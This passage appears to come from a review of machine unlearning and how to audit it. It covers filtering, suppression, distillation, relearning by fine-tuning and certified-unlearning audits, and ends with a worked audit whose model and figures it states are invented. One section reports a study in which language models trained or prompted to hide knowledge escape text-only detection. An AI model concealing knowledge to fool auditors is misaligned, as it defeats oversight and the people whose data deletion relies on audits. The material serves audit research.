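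They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the biology papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best earlier methods, which developers apply after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those methods, circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' scores, as one would expect if there was little left to recover.

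Filtering gives good grounds for claiming that the removed documents left no trace in the model, since the model never trained on them. It doesn't give good grounds for the same claim about facts, because a fact may appear in a document that the filter missed or follow from several harmless ones. A more capable model could also infer more from the remaining text than these fairly weak models did.

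### Training against a subject

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with up to about 1 billion weights. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents.

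To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted new ones as well as a model trained without any filtering. The number of tokens this took was:

| Method | 113 million weights | About 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual medical words | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
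| Filtering with suppression | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

For the largest model, suppression multiplied the necessary training by 20, and the model predicted general text only slightly worse than with filtering alone. But every method failed within the tested budget, and 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens.

These results seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, but the two studies measured different things. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly 75,000 words, which is far too little to teach a model medicine but may be enough to teach it how medical papers read. Predicting such papers well is therefore a weak sign of medical knowledge. On medical questions, suppression kept its advantage over document filtering until the end of fine-tuning, but filtering individual words had caught up with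 suppression by then.

A filtered model is close to a reference model for medicine, and the suppressed model took far longer to learn medicine than the filtered model did. The filtered model started with little or no knowledge from the removed documents, so much of the suppressed model's extra delay must come from resistance to learning rather than missing knowledge. This resistance helps support the budget claim but not the no-trace claim, because the gradient ascent used the medical documents and the weights depend on them. The method would therefore be a poor choice for someone who wants a record erased.

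### Copying behaviour into a fresh network

Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's output probabilities. Lee and colleagues used it to show how little a model's answers can reveal about its weights. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference model's outputs on both languages until the two gave almost the same probabilities.

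When the experimenters fine-tuned the bilingual model and the reference model on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster. A randomly initialised student that had learned to match the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. An auditor who saw only the outputs could hardly have told the two students apart, yet the bilingual one still held a great deal of Korean in its weights. The same thing happened with multiplication and division.

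This suggests a practical method. A developer first unlearns the material in the ordinary way, then distils the unlearned model into a fresh network, which copies the behaviour without copying the weights. Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α)·θ(unlearned) + α·β·N

where N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. With α = 0.6, each weight keeps 40% of its value. Larger values of α gave more resistance to relearning and cost more to repair. At the strongest setting, the result was about as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing power.

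The method worked less well on a realistic problem. With Gemma-2-2B and WMDP, it slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge by about 5 points, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too briefly, with only 0.015% as much text as its original training used.

*Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) reports that students can pick up a teacher's knowledge of subjects that never appear in their own training data. So if an unlearned teacher still gives slightly higher probabilities to the right answers, some of that tendency may pass to the student. Distillation can make a budget claim much more plausible, but it can't establish that no trace of the knowledge reached the student.

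### Supplying what the model lacks

A model that never learned a fact can still repeat it if the prompt contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology abstracts and gave their models the relevant abstract with each one. The models trained on filtered data did well. Adding circuit breaking to filtering stopped them from answering even with the abstract, but every defence failed when the models were both fine-tuned and given the abstract.

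This doesn't show that the filtered models already knew the answers. Success after fine-tuning on texts that teach the subject wouldn't show it either, just as looking something up or taking a course in it doesn't mean a person knew it beforehand.

The no-trace claim doesn't imply the budget claim. A model with no knowledge of a subject can still help someone who supplies the papers, perhaps by explaining them or finding a mistake in a plan. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the information could read it without the model, so the model may add little. That seems right for simple facts but less convincing for a capable model that can apply what it reads. Auditors of hazardous knowledge therefore have to state whether the budget includes documents, search tools and training texts.

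The result then includes the cost of reteaching. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run several thousand, and they think good training data could be the main obstacle. They mention that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make, but that sum also paid for the test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need, so it is a poor estimate of an attacker's costs.

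### Auditing the procedure

A deeper problem with comparing a model to a retrained one is that the two can match even when nothing has been deleted. Suppose a model learns only the average of its training numbers, which are 1, 2 and 3. The average is 2. If somebody asks to have the number 2 deleted, retraining on 1 and 3 gives the same average, so the original model already equals the retrained one. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show that different datasets can produce the same neural network too. They conclude that a developer's only auditable claim is that it used a particular algorithm that outsiders can inspect.

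Certified unlearning makes a claim of that kind. In its simplest form it requires, for every set M of possible final models,

Pr(unlearned model in M) ≤ e^ε · Pr(retrained model in M)

and the same with the two models exchanged. If ε is 0, unlearning and retraining produce every result equally often. If ε is 0.1, no result is more than about 1.1 times as likely under one as under the other.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) tests such claims by running training and unlearning many times. In each run the auditor picks half of a set of candidate batches at random, trains a model on them together with the retain set, and applies the unlearning algorithm to those batches. The auditor then examines the final model and guesses which candidate batches it was trained on. If unlearning works perfectly, the guesses will be right half the time. A higher success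 rate gives a lower bound on ε. The auditor must be able to run the training and unlearning programs but doesn't need to know how they work.

The experimenters used a small image classifier and a small network trained on Shakespeare. Their lower bounds on ε included:

| Unlearning method | Images | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set only | 81.5 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then training on the retain set | 79.5 | 0.2 |
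| A method whose proof assumes a simpler kind of model | 142.5 | 4.2 |
| A certified method that adds noise | about 0 | not tested |

The method with the highest bound for images has a proof, but it assumes a convex loss, roughly one with a single valley, which neural networks don't have. The audit is useful for catching certificates that don't apply to the model being audited.

The contrast with the certified method is smaller than it looks. For the uncertified methods, the auditor guessed about individual images from 4,500 candidates, but for the certified method it guessed about six large batches. There are only 20 ways to choose half of six batches, so even perfect guesses in all 100 runs would have given a bound of at most about 3.2. The bound also stayed near zero when the method's nominal guarantee was as weak as ε = 100,000, so a low result doesn't confirm a strong guarantee.

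A high bound can also mislead, because it covers the whole forget set, here 2,250 images. If the leakage were spread evenly, a bound of 80 would come to about 0.04 per image, and an attacker would learn very little about any one of them. The difference between total and per-image leakage could matter a lot to someone whose request concerns a single record.

Each audit of an uncertified method needed about 60 rounds of training and unlearning, which is practical for fine-tuning a small model but not for pretraining a large one. The audit also tests an algorithm that the developer might not have run on the model it sells. An auditor can sometimes repeat the actual deletion, for example when the developer has trained separate parts of a system on separate portions of the data and only one part has to be retrained. But *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) objects that this exposes the developer's intellectual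 property, and it treats a dishonest provider as a case auditors have to plan for.

### Evidence that the provider makes

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that a provider should be able to offer users evidence of deletion. They point out that the usual tests measure forgetting, retained ability and resistance to membership inference, but not whether the provider can offer this evidence. Even an honest provider that retrained from scratch would face this problem, because an outsider can't see what the model was trained on.

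Their evidence comes from a comparison that only the provider can make. For each answer they compute

G = the average over its tokens of log p(original) − log p(unlearned)

A large G means the unlearned model assigns the answer a much lower probability than the original did. The provider checks whether G separates the deleted records from the retained ones. If it doesn't, further training pushes G towards at least 6 on the deleted records, making each token about 400 times less likely on average. With the largest TOFU forget set, this training raised the AUC for a model unlearned by gradient ascent from 0.62 to 1.00.

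A passing result is weak evidence of deletion, because the provider has trained the model to produce the number that the audit measures. A high AUC also proves little about a single record. Gulati and Wunder ranked records by a similar change in loss and got AUCs above 0.99, but they estimate that if one record in 100 had been deleted, between 21% and 64% of the records flagged by their two best detectors would be false alarms.

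The new gap also makes deleted records easier for outsiders to spot, which could reveal that a person had asked for deletion. Tiwary and colleagues therefore have the *original* model draft each reply, and the system rejects drafts with a high G and tries again. This may support an ordinary-use claim, but it is hard to see how it could count as erasure, because the provider is still running a model that contains the data.

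### Looking for signs of concealment

An auditor might hope to detect concealment without knowing what a model is hiding. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) trained or prompted models to hide their knowledge of harmless subjects such as athletes or wars. They had these models and ordinary ones write short stories on unrelated themes, then trained classifiers to tell the two groups' stories apart.

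When models had been trained to conceal knowledge, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time, even on models and subjects they hadn't seen before. These models also wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more. When models were prompted to conceal knowledge, accuracy was at most 73% for those with 7 to 12 billion weights, even though the classifiers had been trained on stories from the same model. Accuracy fell to chance for models classed in the study as having more than 70 billion weights, including Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Larger classifiers did no better.

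The failure isn't very surprising. A model told to hide what it knows about athletes wouldn't be expected to change how it writes about a haunted house, and larger models may follow the instruction more precisely. But this is a problem for an auditor who can only read text, because a provider could add such an instruction before the audit. An auditor with the weights can run the model without the provider's prompt. The result is a good argument for giving auditors the weights, but it doesn't show that large models can hide knowledge from every kind of audit.

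### An example audit statement

Suppose a language school fine-tunes Sandpiper-7B, an invented model, on letters from 10,000 pupils. Two hundred former pupils ask the school to delete their letters, and it applies NPO with a retain term. An auditor asks each model for the pupils' home towns. The auditor uses 100 of the 200 pupils to choose prompts and for retraining, and tests on the other 100. All the numbers are invented:

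| Method | Original | Unlearned | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary question | 91% | 4% | 4% |
| Best of 40 prompts | 94% | 6% | 5% |
| Any right answer in 100 samples | 99% | 32% | 30% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 90% | 7% | 5% |
| Fine-tuning on the first 100 pupils' letters | 93% | 19% | 5% |

The auditor's statement could then read:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claims examined | Ordinary use; the budget claim for chat users; the budget claim for anyone with the weights |
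| Model | The full-precision weights and the 4-bit version that pupils use, without the school's prompt |
| Budget | Two auditors for ten working days, with full access to the weights |
| Methods | 3,000 realistic conversations, 40 prompts in four languages, repeated sampling, rounding, and fine-tuning at six learning rates |
| Reference model | Three models fine-tuned from the same starting point without the 200 pupils' letters, averaged, with the same search over settings |
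| Check for damage | Perplexity on retained letters rose by 3% |
| Ordinary use | Supported. No conversation revealed a deleted letter, so the rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence |
| Chat users | Supported within the budget. The best prompt did 1 point better than on the reference |
| Anyone with the weights | Not supported. Fine-tuning brought out 14 points more than from the reference |
| Remaining uncertainty | With 100 pupils, the auditor can't rule out a true gap of about 6 points for the best prompt. Untested prompts may work better, and home towns may be easier or harder to recover than other details |

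The 14-point difference also refutes the no-trace claim, because one pupil's letter doesn't reveal where another lives. After subtracting the reference score, the auditor recovered (19 − 5)/(93 − 5), or 16%, of what the original model knew about the towns. Reporting only the 32% from repeated sampling would have made the unlearning look much worse than it was, since a model that never saw the letters reached 30%.

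The school now has three models that never saw the letters and could use one of them. Gulati and Wunder make the same point about retraining, and suggest paying for it occasionally to check a cheaper method that will handle later requests. Based on these results, the school could keep using NPO for a model that pupils reach only through a chat window, but it shouldn't publish the weights.
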